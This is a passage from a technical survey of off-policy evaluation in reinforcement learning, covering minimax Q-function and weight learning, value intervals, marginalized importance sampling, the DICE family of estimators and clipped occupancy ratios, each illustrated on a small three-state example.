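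According to Uehara and colleagues, Feng and colleagues proposed essentially this kernel loss in 2019 for learning state values from the target policy's own data. Feng's group did not interpret the critic as an importance weight, the interpretation that makes an off-policy guarantee for $J(\pi)$ possible.

### Squared and average objectives compared

If $F$ contains $Q^\pi$ and the relevant critic class is correct, both objectives give a value error of order $n^{-1/2}$. Their errors differ when $F$ does not contain $Q^\pi$. Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two objectives for learning an optimal policy. Learning needs weights for every policy the method might output, while evaluation needs them for only one, but the error terms come from the same identity and also apply to evaluation.

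With a misspecified $F$ and unlimited data, the squared objective (with a complete critic) guarantees a value error of order

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{C_2\,\min_{f\in F}\mathcal{E}(f)},$$

and the average objective one of order

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\min_{f\in F}\max_{w\in W}|L(w,f)|.$$

If $W$ contains only the true ratio, the second is never larger than the first, again by Cauchy–Schwarz. The coverage coefficient multiplies the approximation error in the squared case but affects only the sampling error in the average case, because there the weights have already corrected the distribution.

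Two candidates from the discussion of the squared Bellman error show that this can change which function wins. Candidate A adds 0.3 to the true Q-function everywhere. Candidate B adds 0.15 at the two $x$ pairs and subtracts 0.15 at $u$ and $v$, so its value error is half as large. Suppose $F$ contains only these two:

| Objective | Candidate A | Candidate B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared Bellman error | 0.0225 | 0.0506 | A |
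| Average objective, $W=\{w^\pi\}$ | 0.15 | 0.075 | B |
| Average objective, $W=\{w^\pi,\,w'\}$ | 0.15 | 0.225 | A |
| Actual value error | 0.3 | 0.15 | |

The weight $w'$ in the third row is 2 at the two $x$ pairs and 0 at $u$ and $v$. It is non-negative with mean 1, but it isn't the target policy's ratio, and it penalises B for errors that partly cancel under the target policy. Xie and Jiang note more generally that superfluous weights can erode the advantage of the average objective. This is a serious qualification, because anyone who knew which weights were superfluous would not need the class.

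Errors in $W$ matter in a milder way than one might expect. If $W$ lacks $w^\pi$, the additional error is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\min_{w\in W}\max_{f\in F}\big|\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[(w^\pi-w)(f-Tf)]\big|.$$

A weight can be far from the true ratio as long as the difference, multiplied by any candidate's Bellman error, averages to zero. Xie and Jiang's version takes the minimum over a larger set that includes signed combinations of the weights. They also point out that one can rescale the class freely, because multiplying every weight by the same number leaves the minimiser unchanged.

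The sampling errors also differ slightly. The average objective has the extra $1/n$ term with the maximum weight. The squared objective has terms of order $n^{-1/4}$, but each is multiplied by the fourth root of an approximation error, so these terms vanish when the classes are correct. On the available theory, the average objective is preferable for someone who has a good idea of the occupancy ratio but doubts the Q-function class, while someone with a plausible complete class and little idea of the ratio has more reason to use the squared objective.

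### Value intervals

A single estimate gives no sign of a misspecified class. Jiang and Huang, in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization* (2020), and Feng and colleagues in the same year derived upper and lower bounds on $J(\pi)$ from the same ingredients. As Jiang and Xie present the idea, one keeps every candidate that the weights fail to reject,

$$F_\epsilon=\Big\{f\in F:\max_{w\in W}|\hat L(w,f)|\le\epsilon\Big\},$$

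and reports the smallest and largest $J_f$ among them. The threshold $\epsilon$ has to be large enough for sampling error. If $F$ contains $Q^\pi$, then $Q^\pi$ survives and the interval contains $J(\pi)$, whatever the weights are. If $W$ also contains $w^\pi$, every survivor has a value close to $J(\pi)$ and the interval is short.

In the example, let $F$ contain the true Q-function, the biased function with value 0.474, and the bad candidate from the first section, which differs from $Q^\pi$ only at $(x,a)$ and has value 1. With unlimited data we can set $\epsilon=0$. All three functions have an average Bellman error of zero under constant weights, so $W=\{1\}$ gives the interval from 0.474 to 1. Adding $w^\pi$ to $W$ leaves only the true Q-function, and the interval shrinks to its value, 0.5. If $F$ contained only the biased function, constant weights would give an interval containing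 only the wrong value, 0.474. Adding $w^\pi$ would then leave no candidates, which would signal a problem.

A variant without a threshold corrects each candidate's value by its weighted Bellman error:

$$A(w,f)=J_f-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}L(w,f).$$

By the value-error identity, $A(w^\pi,f)=J(\pi)$ for every $f$. Also, $A(w,Q^\pi)=J(\pi)$ for every $w$, because the correction is zero. So if $F$ contains $Q^\pi$, we can fix any weight, and $J(\pi)$ lies between the smallest and largest values of $A(w,f)$ over $F$. A poor weight makes this interval longer, but it still contains $J(\pi)$, so we can search for the weight that makes it shortest. If instead $W$ contains $w^\pi$ and we don't trust $F$, we can fix any function and take the smallest and largest values over $W$. With $W=\{1,w^\pi\}$, this gives an interval from 0.474 to 0.5, which contains $J(\pi)$ even though we fixed the biased function.

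These statements are about exact averages, so a finite log requires a margin at both ends. They also depend on at least one class being correct, which the log alone can't establish. They are useful because they separate uncertainty from having too few records from uncertainty due to classes that leave the value undetermined however many records there are. A confidence interval from resampling the log would miss or mix up these two sources.

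### How fast, and whether the function is recovered

An accurate $J_{\hat f}$ doesn't imply an accurate $\hat f$. If $w^\pi is the only weight, the constant function 1/2 has zero weighted Bellman error in the example, and so does $1-Q^\pi$, which is 3/4 at $v$ and −1/4 at $u$. Both give the correct estimate of 0.5, but the first assigns $u$ and $v$ the same value and the second ranks them in the wrong order. Such functions are good enough for estimating $J(\pi)$, but using them to choose actions would be dangerous.

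*Finite Sample Analysis of Minimax Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Uehara, Imaizumi and colleagues, 2021) gives conditions under which $Q^\pi$ can be recovered, along with convergence rates. It replaces the requirement that $W$ contain the occupancy ratio with a form of completeness. For some constant $c>0$, $W$ must contain $c\,(f-Tf)$ for every candidate $f$. Choosing $w=c\,(\hat f-T\hat f)$ gives $L(w,\hat f)=c\,\mathcal{E}(\hat f)$, so when the objective is small, the squared Bellman error is also small and $\hat f$ nearly satisfies the Bellman equation on the data.

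This argument has a cost in speed. The objective is accurate to order $n^{-1/2}$, so the *squared* Bellman error is of that order and its root is only of order $n^{-1/4}$. The value error inherits the slower rate. The remedy is to subtract a penalty on the size of the weight,

$$\min_{f\in F}\,\max_{w\in W}\;\hat L(w,f)-\lambda\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}[w^2],$$

which they call a stabiliser. Here $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ is the average over the log, and $W$ contains $-w$ whenever it contains $w$, which makes the absolute value unnecessary. When $f$ is nearly right, the penalty makes large weights unprofitable, so the maximising weight is small. A small weight also multiplies the noise by a small number, and the objective becomes more precise exactly where precision is needed. With $\lambda=\tfrac12$ this is the estimator of Antos and colleagues in the dual form that Dai and colleagues use, so the squared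 and the average objective are two settings of one min-max problem.

The table gives the rates for the value error up to logarithmic factors. The third column is for classes of finite VC dimension (a measure of capacity), such as linear functions of a fixed number of features. The fourth is for a richer class, such as functions of two variables with two bounded derivatives.

| Assumptions besides $Q^\pi\in F$ | Penalty | Finite VC dimension | Richer class | Function recovered |
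|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ contains $w^\pi$ | no | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | no |
| $W$ contains multiples of all Bellman errors | no | $n^{-1/4}$ | $n^{-1/4}$ | yes, in Bellman error |
| $W$ contains multiples of all Bellman errors | yes | $n^{-1/2}$ | $n^{-1/3}$ | yes, in Bellman error |

Realizability of both functions already gives the best rate for $J(\pi)$, and in the richer class this rate is strictly better than that of completeness with a penalty, so stronger assumptions do not always give faster rates. Completeness adds convergence of the function, and the penalty recovers some or all of the speed. All three rows assume bounded occupancy ratios, even where the method never models them.

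Uehara and colleagues prove the same pattern of rates for minimax weight learning, which swaps the roles of the two classes, learning $w^\pi$ with value functions as critics. Their fast rate was the first for estimating occupancy ratios with general function classes.

### The instrumental-variable view

Convergence in Bellman error is still not convergence to $Q^\pi$. The remaining gap is familiar from econometrics. In a nonparametric instrumental-variable problem, one looks for an unknown function $h$ satisfying

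$$\mathbb{E}[Y-h(X)\mid Z]=0,$$

where $Z$, the instrument, is a variable that is informative about $X$ but unrelated to the noise in $Y$. The Bellman equation has this form too:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma Q^\pi(s',\pi)-Q^\pi(s,a)\,\big|\,s,a\big]=0.$$

The logged pair $(s,a)$ is the instrument, and each weight $w(s,a)$ tests one consequence of the equation.

Instrumental-variable problems are often ill-posed, meaning that small errors in the equation can go with large errors in the solution. Averaging $h(X)$ over everything compatible with $Z$ smooths it out. A rapidly oscillating error in $h$ may hardly change that average, so the data barely constrain it. Uehara and colleagues handle the corresponding danger in their 2021 analysis with what they call a recovery assumption: there is a constant $\kappa$ such that

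$$\|f-Q^\pi\|\le\kappa\,\|f-Tf\|\quad\text{for every } f\in F,$$

where both norms are root mean squares on the data. They allow $\kappa$ to grow with the sample size, as it might if one uses a richer class for a larger log, and they relate the assumption to a common one in the instrumental-variable literature.

Their general sufficient condition, $\gamma\sqrt{C_mC_\eta}<1$, is restrictive. Here $C_\eta$ is the largest ratio of the two policies' action probabilities, and $C_m$ is the largest ratio of next-state to current-state frequencies in the data. In the example, $C_\eta=2$ and $C_m=1$, so the condition holds at $\gamma=0.5$, with $\kappa\approx3.4$, but fails for any discount factor above 0.71. They also show that the recovery assumption can hold for linear classes when this condition fails, and that it holds for finite processes whenever the data contain every state-action pair.

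The Bellman equation can be expected to behave better than a generic instrumental-variable problem because the unknown function appears in it both averaged over next states and directly, as $f(s,a)$. An oscillating error that disappears from the average still shows up in the direct term. The errors that are hard to detect are smooth ones, such as a constant offset.

The value-error identity makes this precise. Applied to a process that starts at a given pair, it expresses $f-Q^\pi$ at that pair as $1/(1-\gamma)$ times an average Bellman error. Squaring this and averaging over the data gives

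$$\|f-Q^\pi\|\le\frac{\sqrt{C_D}}{1-\gamma}\,\|f-Tf\|,$$

where $C_D$ is the largest ratio between the occupancy of the target policy *started from the data distribution* and the data distribution itself. In the example $C_D=\tfrac32$ and the factor is about 2.4. At $\gamma=0.9$, where the previous condition fails, $C_D$ is 1.9 and the factor is about 14. So with this stronger kind of coverage the problem is well-posed at any fixed discount factor, and what remains of the ill-posedness is the familiar dependence on the horizon. Without it, an estimate of $J(\pi)$ can still be accurate while the function behind it is badly wrong in states that the starting distribution rarely leads to.

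## Learning the occupancy ratio instead of the value function

Minimax Q-function learning uses weights only to test candidate value functions. With the true occupancy ratio in hand, we would not need a value function at all. $J(\pi)$ is an average reward under $d^\pi$, and the ratio turns an average over the log into that average:

$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w^\pi(s,a)\,r\big].$$

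Marginalized importance sampling estimates $w^\pi$ and substitutes it into this formula. In the three-state example, only $u$ gives a reward, its ratio is 1, and it makes up a quarter of the log. The weighted average reward is 1/4, and dividing by $1-\gamma=\tfrac12$ gives 1/2.

Each record gets one marginal weight, which depends only on its own state and action, whereas trajectory importance sampling multiplies the ratios of all the choices along the way. The marginal weight is the average of the cumulative weights of all trajectories that reach the same place, and it varies much less than they do. For example, a trajectory that has passed through $x$ ten times and is now in $u$ has a cumulative weight of 1,024 with probability 3/2,048 and 0 otherwise, which averages to 3/2. At that step the target policy is in $u$ with probability 3/4 and the behaviour policy with probability 1/2, and the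 ratio of these is also 3/2.

This averaging requires different trajectories to reach the same state. Uehara and colleagues show that if the "state" is the entire history, the marginal ratio equals the cumulative product, and the method reduces to per-decision importance sampling.

### Estimating the state distribution step by step

For a process that ends after $H$ steps, Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, estimate the target policy's state distribution at each step from its estimate at the step before. Let $n_s$ be the number of logged trajectories that are in state $s$ at step $t$. The method weights each of them by the ratio for its current action only:

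$$\hat P_t(s'\mid s)=\frac1{n_s}\sum_{i:\,s_t^i=s}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s)}{\mu(a_t^i\mid s)}\,\mathbf 1\{s_{t+1}^i=s'\},\qquad \hat r_t(s)=\frac1{n_s}\sum_{i:\,s_t^i=s}\frac{\pi(a_t^i\mid s)}{\mu(a_t^i\mid s)}\,r_t^i.$$

Starting from the initial distribution, it then computes $\hat d_{t+1}(s')=\sum_s\hat P_t(s'\mid s)\,\hat d_t(s)$ and estimates the total reward as $\sum_t\sum_s\hat d_t(s)\,\hat r_t(s)$. Discounting multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. A trajectory that took $b$ at its first visit to $x$ still contributes to the estimates at every later step.

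The method requires states to recur at each step, but not actions, so it also works with continuous actions. It requires the behaviour policy's action probabilities. The analysis assumes that rewards have bounded means and variances and that, at each step, the behaviour policy has positive probability of reaching every state the target policy reaches. It also assumes that the ratios of target to behaviour probabilities are bounded, by $\tau_s$ for states at any step and by $\tau_a$ for actions.

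Errors in $\hat d_t$ carry over to $\hat d_{t+1}$, and a careless analysis lets them multiply. Xie and colleagues avoid this by studying a fictitious estimator that uses the true transition probabilities wherever a state has too few visits. It is unbiased and almost always equal to the real estimator. Working backwards from the last step, they show that the variance of the estimated state probabilities grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Once the number of trajectories $n$ is large enough, the mean squared error is, up to lower-order terms,

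$$\frac1n\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\omega_t^2\;\mathrm{Var}_\mu(\rho_t\,Y_t\mid s_t)\big].$$

Here $\omega_t$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of being in the logged state at step $t$, $\rho_t$ is the ratio of their probabilities of the logged action, and $Y_t$ is the reward at step $t$ plus the target policy's expected remaining reward from the next state. In the worst case this is of order $\tau_a\tau_sH^3R_{\max}^2/n$, apart from a smaller term for reward noise. The growth is cubic in the horizon instead of exponential. The value itself can grow in proportion to $H$, in which case the squared *relative* error grows only like $H$. If the remaining reward never exceeds a constant, as in a game with one prize at the end, the dependence on $H$ is linear.

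One factor of $H$ comes from noise in the action weights. Suppose that 510 of 1,000 trajectories in the example take $a$ at the first step, of which 380 reach $u$ and 130 reach $v$. Each has weight 2, so the estimated probabilities are 0.76 and 0.26, which add up to 1.02. The extra 2% multiplies all the reward that is still to come. (In their experiments Xie and colleagues rescale the probabilities to sum to 1, which removes this noise here.)

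Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, remove the action weights. They estimate $P_t(s'\mid s,a)$ by counting, which gives $380/510\approx0.745$ for $u$ after $a$, and average over actions using the target policy's known probabilities. This doesn't require the behaviour policy's probabilities, but every relevant state-action pair now has to recur, so the action set must be finite. The worst-case mean squared error falls to order $\tau_a\tau_sH^2R_{\max}^2/n$. The factor is $H^2$ rather than $H^3$ because the $H$ per-step variances, each of which could be as large as $H^2R_{\max}^2$, add up under the target policy to at most the variance of a single total reward, which never exceeds $H^2R_{\max}^2/4$.

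For long trajectories in the running example, the leading terms of the variance per trajectory are:

| Estimator | $\gamma=0.5$ | $\gamma=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Per-decision importance sampling | 0.39 | grows exponentially with length |
| Xie and colleagues, without rescaling | 0.37 | 37.6 |
| Yin and Wang | 0.10 | 0.88 |

With heavy discounting, marginalizing alone hardly helps, because most of the noise comes from the first choice. At $\gamma=0.9$, marginalizing keeps finite a variance that would otherwise grow without bound, and counting then reduces the variance by another factor of about 40.

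Yin and Wang point out that their method beats averaging the observed returns even when the target policy is the behaviour policy. In the example, averaging has a variance of 1/15 per trajectory in that case, while their estimator has a variance of 1/20 because it uses the known probability of choosing $a$, one-half, instead of the observed share. They describe the method as essentially a model-based estimator. They left open whether the extra factor of $H$ is unavoidable with infinitely many actions, as Xie and colleagues conjectured.

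Both methods keep a separate estimate for each step, which suits processes that change over time but wastes data when the process doesn't change. To reach a standard error of 0.05 at $\gamma=0.5$, Yin and Wang's method needs about 40 trajectories, while pooling the transitions from all steps needs about 130 transitions, or seven trajectories of 20 steps.

### The flow equation and the balance condition

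In a stationary discounted process, a single equation describes the occupancy. Separating the first term from the sum that defines $d^\pi$ gives the flow equation,

$$d^\pi(s',a')=(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s')\,\pi(a'\mid s')+\gamma\,\pi(a'\mid s')\sum_{s,a}P(s'\mid s,a)\,d^\pi(s,a).$$

The occupancy of a state-action pair is the probability mass that starts there plus the mass that arrives from its predecessors, whereas the pair's value depends on its successors.

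This direction causes a sampling problem. The inflow into $s'$ is an average over the pairs that lead to it, and in a large state space the log rarely shows two different pairs leading to the same state. Test functions get around this in the same way that weights did for the Bellman equation. Multiply the flow equation by any bounded function $f(s',a')$, sum over all pairs, and write $d^\pi$ as $w^\pi d^D$:

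$$\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w^\pi(s,a)\big(f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big]=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0[f].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_0$ averages over the starting state and the target policy's first action, so $\mathbb{E}_0[f]$ equals $J_f$. This balance condition contains no squares, rewards, or unknown occupancy, and one logged next state gives an unbiased estimate of its left side.

In the example, taking $f$ to be the indicator of each pair in turn gives four equations:

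$$w(x,a)=2+\tfrac12\big(w(u)+w(v)\big),\quad w(x,b)=0,$$
$$w(u)=\tfrac38w(x,a)+\tfrac18w(x,b),\quad w(v)=\tfrac18w(x,a)+\tfrac38w(x,b).$$

Their only solution is 8/3, 0, 1 and 1/3, the true ratio.

### A ratio over states

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, turned the balance condition into an estimator. (This is a different group from Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, who analysed trajectory weights a year later.) They split the ratio into two factors,

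$$w^\pi(s,a)=\frac{d^\pi(s)}{d^D(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)},$$

and learn only the state ratio, since the action ratio is known if the behaviour policy is. In the example the state ratio at $x$ is $\tfrac23\div\tfrac12=\tfrac43$. Multiplying it by 2 for $a$ and 0 for $b$ gives 8/3 and 0. The method picks the state ratio whose largest violation of the balance condition, over a critic class of functions of the state, is smallest. With a kernel class the inner maximum again has a closed form, which multiplies the residuals of two records by the similarity of their next states.

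The motivating example for this method is the ring of states from the discussion of trajectory weights. In the long run both policies visit all states equally often, so the state ratio is 1 everywhere. If one policy goes right 40% of the time and the other 60%, each record's weight is 3/2 or 2/3. The variance of these weights is 1/6 at any horizon, while the variance of the trajectory weights was in the millions.

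Their discounted loss assumes that the data follow the behaviour policy's own discounted occupancy, so one has to weight each record by a discount based on its time step. Uehara and colleagues give a simpler version that works with any data distribution over states. It still needs the behaviour policy's probabilities, but real logs often lack them or mix several policies. One can estimate the probabilities from the log, but this adds another source of error.

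### Ratios over state-action pairs

The balance condition itself contains no behaviour probabilities. Minimax weight learning, by Uehara and colleagues, therefore applies it directly to functions of state and action. Write

$$B(w,f)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0[f]-\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w(s,a)\big(f(s,a)-\gamma f(s',\pi)\big)\big]$$

for the violation and $\hat B$ for its estimate from the log. The method computes

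$$\hat w=\arg\min_{w\in W}\,\max_{f\in F}|\hat B(w,f)|$$

and estimates $J(\pi)$ by the average of $\hat w(s,a)\,r$ over the log, divided by $1-\gamma$. Value functions are now the critics.

With the four indicators as critics and all weights allowed, this solves the four equations using observed frequencies. The result is the same as counting, so about 130 transitions again give a standard error of 0.05. A weighted average using the true ratio would need 300. The estimated ratio does better because it adapts to the log. If $u$ happens to make up 30% of the records instead of 25%, the average with the true ratio gives its reward too much weight, while the estimated weight at $u$ falls to compensate. Liu and colleagues' version does not reach the same variance in finite processes because it multiplies by the true action ratios.

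Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019), in *DualDICE*, had already removed the behaviour policy by a less direct route. They start from

$$\min_x\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[x(s,a)^2]-\mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[x(s,a)].$$

At each pair this is a quadratic, $\tfrac12d^D x^2-d^\pi x$, with its minimum at $x=d^\pi/d^D=w^\pi$. The trouble is the second term, since the log has no samples from $d^\pi$. Their remedy is a change of variables. They write $x$ as the difference between a function $\nu$ and its discounted expected next value,

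$$x(s,a)=\nu(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\mid s,a}[\nu(s',\pi)].$$

The average of such a difference over $d^\pi$ telescopes to $(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}_0[\nu]$, which needs only starting states. What remains is a squared Bellman error with zero reward, minus a linear term that keeps the solution away from zero. The square brings back the double-sampling problem, and Nachum and colleagues solve it with the same duality that Dai and colleagues used for the Bellman error:

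$$\min_\nu\max_\zeta\;\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[\zeta(s,a)\big(\nu(s,a)-\gamma\nu(s',\pi)\big)-\tfrac12\zeta(s,a)^2\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0[\nu].$$

At the solution $\zeta$ is the occupancy ratio, and $\nu$ is the value function the target policy would have if the reward were $w^\pi$. In the example $\nu$ is 37/9 at $(x,a)$, 23/18 at $(x,b)$, 55/18 at $u$ and 43/18 at $v$. (Half of 37/9 is 37/18, the coverage number $C_2$, and in general $(1-\gamma)\mathbb{E}_0[\nu]$ equals $C_2$ at the solution.)

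It is hard to say in advance which class contains $\nu$, because $\nu$ depends on both the data distribution and the process. Uehara and colleagues also note that a kernel critic reduces their own method to a single minimisation but doesn't do so for DualDICE. Nachum and colleagues assume bounded ratios and guarantee a *mean squared* error that shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, plus approximation and optimisation errors. The error itself then shrinks only like $n^{-1/4}$.

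| Method | What it learns | Behaviour policy's probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | state distribution at each step | needed |
| Yin and Wang | transition frequencies at each step | not needed |
| Liu and colleagues | occupancy ratio over states | needed |
| Nachum and colleagues | occupancy ratio over pairs, through $\nu$ | not needed |
| Uehara and colleagues | occupancy ratio over pairs | not needed |

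### One objective behind the variants

The method of Liu and colleagues also covers undiscounted problems, where the goal is the long-run average reward, but it requires the behaviour policy's probabilities. DualDICE works without them, but only in discounted problems. *GenDICE* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) estimates the ratio in undiscounted problems without those probabilities. At $\gamma=1$ the starting term in the balance condition vanishes, so any multiple of the true ratio satisfies the condition, including zero. GenDICE therefore minimises a divergence between the two sides of the condition and adds a penalty that pushes the average weight towards 1. The paper also applies the method to PageRank, the long-run share of visits that a random surfer makes to each web page.

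*GradientDICE* (2020) gives a two-state example where gradient-based training of GenDICE can get stuck. Each weight is the square of a parameter, which keeps the weights positive. The derivative with respect to a parameter therefore has that parameter as a factor, so it is zero when the parameter is zero. If both weights are zero and the other variables have suitable values, the whole gradient is zero, even though the correct weight is 1 in both states. GradientDICE uses a different objective that doesn't depend on forcing the weights to be positive.

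*Off-Policy Evaluation via the Regularized Lagrangian* (2020) places these methods in one family. Its core is

$$\max_w\min_q\;(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_0[q]+\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w(s,a)\big(\alpha r+\gamma q(s',\pi)-q(s,a)\big)\big],$$

where $\alpha$ is 0 or 1, with optional penalties on $w$ or $q$ and an optional constraint that the weights average 1. Minimax weight learning has $\alpha=0$ and no penalty. DualDICE has $\alpha=0$ and a quadratic penalty on $w$, with $q=-\nu$. GenDICE and GradientDICE penalise $q$ and control the average weight.

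The penalties can change the solution. For unrestricted functions, setting the derivative in $w$ to zero gives the Bellman equation, and setting the derivative in $q$ to zero gives the flow equation. A penalty on $q$ alters only the flow equation. With $\alpha=1$, the solution for $q$ is still exact, but the weights are not. In the running example, a penalty of $\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[q^2]$ produces weights that give an estimate of $J(\pi)$ of 1.47 instead of 0.5. With $\alpha=0$, the same penalty doesn't change the solution, because $q=0$ there and the penalty's derivative is zero.

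### The error of an arbitrary weight function

Let $J[w]=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w\,r]/(1-\gamma)$ be the estimate that a weight function $w$ gives with unlimited data. The Bellman equation says that the expected reward at a logged pair is $Q^\pi(s,a)$ minus the discounted expected value of $Q^\pi(s',\pi)$. Substituting this for $r$, and using $J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_0[Q^\pi]$, gives

$$J(\pi)-J[w]=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,B(w,Q^\pi).$$

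The error of any weight function $w$ is the amount by which it violates the balance condition when the test function is the true Q-function, $Q^\pi$. So if the convex hull of $F$ contains $Q^\pi$, the error is at most $\max_{f\in F}|B(w,f)|/(1-\gamma)$.

For finite classes the sampling argument is the one used for minimax Q-function learning, since each record contributes at most $V_{\max}\|W\|_\infty$ to $\hat B$. If $W$ contains $w^\pi$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to a constant,

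$$|\hat J-J(\pi)|\lesssim\frac{V_{\max}\|W\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|F||W|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

This bound includes the error from averaging $\hat w\,r$ over the log, which is of the same order in $n$. If $W$ doesn't contain the true ratio, the bound has an extra term, $\min_{w\in W}\max_{f\in F}|B(w,f)|/(1-\gamma)$, which can still be zero. In the example, the constant weight 1 gives exactly 1/2 because the logged average reward equals the target policy's. If $Q^\pi$ is the only critic, the extra term is zero when $W$ contains this weight, since $B(1,Q^\pi)=0$.

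Constant weights would fail for other rewards. If $v$ gave a reward of 1 and $u$ gave 0, the true value would be 1/6, but they would still give 1/2. A weight function that satisfies the balance condition for every $f$ is correct for every reward function, so one can learn the ratio once from a log without rewards and reuse it. A learned Q-function is valid only for the reward it was trained on. The benefit of reusing the ratio is limited, though, because the critic class then has to contain the Q-function for each reward of interest.

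Side by side, the assumptions of the two min-max methods are as follows.

| | Minimax Q-function learning | Minimax weight learning |
|---|---|---|
| Learned function | $Q^\pi$, in $F$ | $w^\pi$, in $W$ |
| Critics | hull of $W$ contains $w^\pi$ | hull of $F$ contains $Q^\pi$ |
| Error if the learned class is wrong | $\min_f\max_w\lvert L(w,f)\rvert/(1-\gamma)$ | $\min_w\max_f\lvert B(w,f)\rvert/(1-\gamma)$ |
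| Bellman completeness | not needed | not needed |
| Final step | average $\hat f$ over starting states | average $\hat w\,r$ over the log |
| Sampling error | order $n^{-1/2}$ | order $n^{-1/2}$ |

In theory, the critic should be whichever function one can model more reliably, the occupancy ratio or the value function. An error in the learned class keeps the objective large, but the objective doesn't reveal an error in the critic class.

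### When the ratio doesn't exist

The symmetry in the table breaks down when the log doesn't cover every state-action pair that the target policy visits. The ratio $d^\pi/d^D$ is then undefined, whereas $Q^\pi$ is defined for every process and policy, regardless of the data.

Suppose the behaviour policy in the example always takes $b$. Half the records are then at $(x,b)$, 1/8 at $u$ and 3/8 at $v$, and $(x,a)$ never occurs. Let both classes contain all functions on state-action pairs, logged or not. For any number $c$, Q-function learning can set $f(x,a)=c$, $f(u)=1+c/2$, $f(v)=c/2$ and $f(x,b)=1/8+c/4$, and satisfy the Bellman equation at every logged pair. The objective is zero whatever the value of $c$, and the estimate is $c$.

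On the same log, the violation in weight learning serves as a warning. For the critic that is 1 at $(x,a)$ and 0 elsewhere, the violation is 1/2 plus half the weighted share of $u$ and $v$, so no non-negative weights can bring it below 1/2.

Weight learning can succeed even here if the critic class is small enough. Suppose we use the class from the discussion of coverage, where we know that $a$ is worth 1/4 more than $b$ and $u$ is worth 1 more than $v$, but not the overall levels. Weights of 4/3 at $(x,b)$, 2 at $u$ and 2/9 at $v$ then satisfy the balance condition for every critic, and the estimate is $2\cdot\tfrac18\cdot2=\tfrac12$. These weights reproduce the target policy's occupancy with all the mass at $(x,a)$ moved to $(x,b)$. But if we wrongly assumed that $a$ and $b$ were worth the same, the objective would again reach zero and the estimate would be 1/6, the value of always taking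 $b$. The log has no data on $a$, so the critic class has to supply the difference in value between $a$ and $b$.

Even when the ratio exists, it can be unbounded. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, separate missing support from thin overlap, where the ratio is finite everywhere but has no upper limit. Thin overlap arises easily with continuous actions. If both policies draw actions from normal distributions and the target's variance is at least twice the behaviour's, the action ratio has an infinite second moment. Chen and colleagues report a result by Mehrabi and Wager that an estimator combining a truncated ratio with a value function keeps the standard convergence rate when the stationary ratio has a finite second moment. Otherwise, the estimator is still consistent but converges more slowly.

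### Clipped ratios

Because the ratio may not exist, one can instead estimate a quantity that the log always supports. *Reinforcement Learning in Low-Rank MDPs with Density Features* (Huang, Chen and Jiang, 2023) does this for a process with $H$ steps. Its recursively clipped occupancy $\bar d_t$ starts from the true initial distribution. Each step caps $\bar d_t(s)$ at $C_s$ times the data's state probability and $\pi(a\mid s)$ at $C_a$ times the behaviour policy's probability, then passes what is left through the transitions.

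The mass above the thresholds disappears, so $\bar d_t$ never exceeds the true state distribution, and the two are equal if the thresholds never bind. With non-negative rewards, the value computed from $\bar d_t$ is therefore a lower bound on the true value. This is useful for choosing a policy, since a policy can't look good merely because the log contains little data about it.

For evaluation the bound can be far too low. Suppose the behaviour policy in the running example takes $a$ only 10% of the time. The action ratio is 10, and a threshold of $C_a=5$ halves the probability of $a$. Half the mass then disappears at every visit to $x$, so the first possible reward keeps 1/2 of its expected size, the next 1/4, and so on. The clipped value is

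$$\tfrac34\Big(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac18+\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac1{32}+\cdots\Big)=\tfrac3{14}\approx0.21,$$

less than half of the true 0.5. Raising the threshold to 10 removes the bias but admits larger weights and needs more data. If the log never contains $a$, the clipped value is 0, which is a valid lower bound and tells us nothing.

Huang and colleagues learn the clipped occupancy by regression, without a critic. Let $w_t$ be the state ratio at step $t$. Among the logged transitions that end in a given state $s'$, the average of $w_t(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)/\mu(a\mid s)$ is exactly the probability of being in $s'$ at the next step under the target policy, divided by the same probability under the data. For example, three quarters of the logged transitions from $x$ into $u$ come from $a$, with weight 2, and the rest from $b$, with weight 0, so the average is 3/2, the correct ratio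 after one step. Least squares can therefore fit the next ratio as a function of $s'$. Regressing the occupancy itself would not work, because the average would weight each predecessor state by how often it appears in the log.

At each step, the algorithm estimates the data's current-state and next-state distributions by maximum likelihood and clips its current estimate. It then runs this regression and multiplies the fitted ratio by the estimated next-state distribution. The algorithm requires known action probabilities for the behaviour policy.

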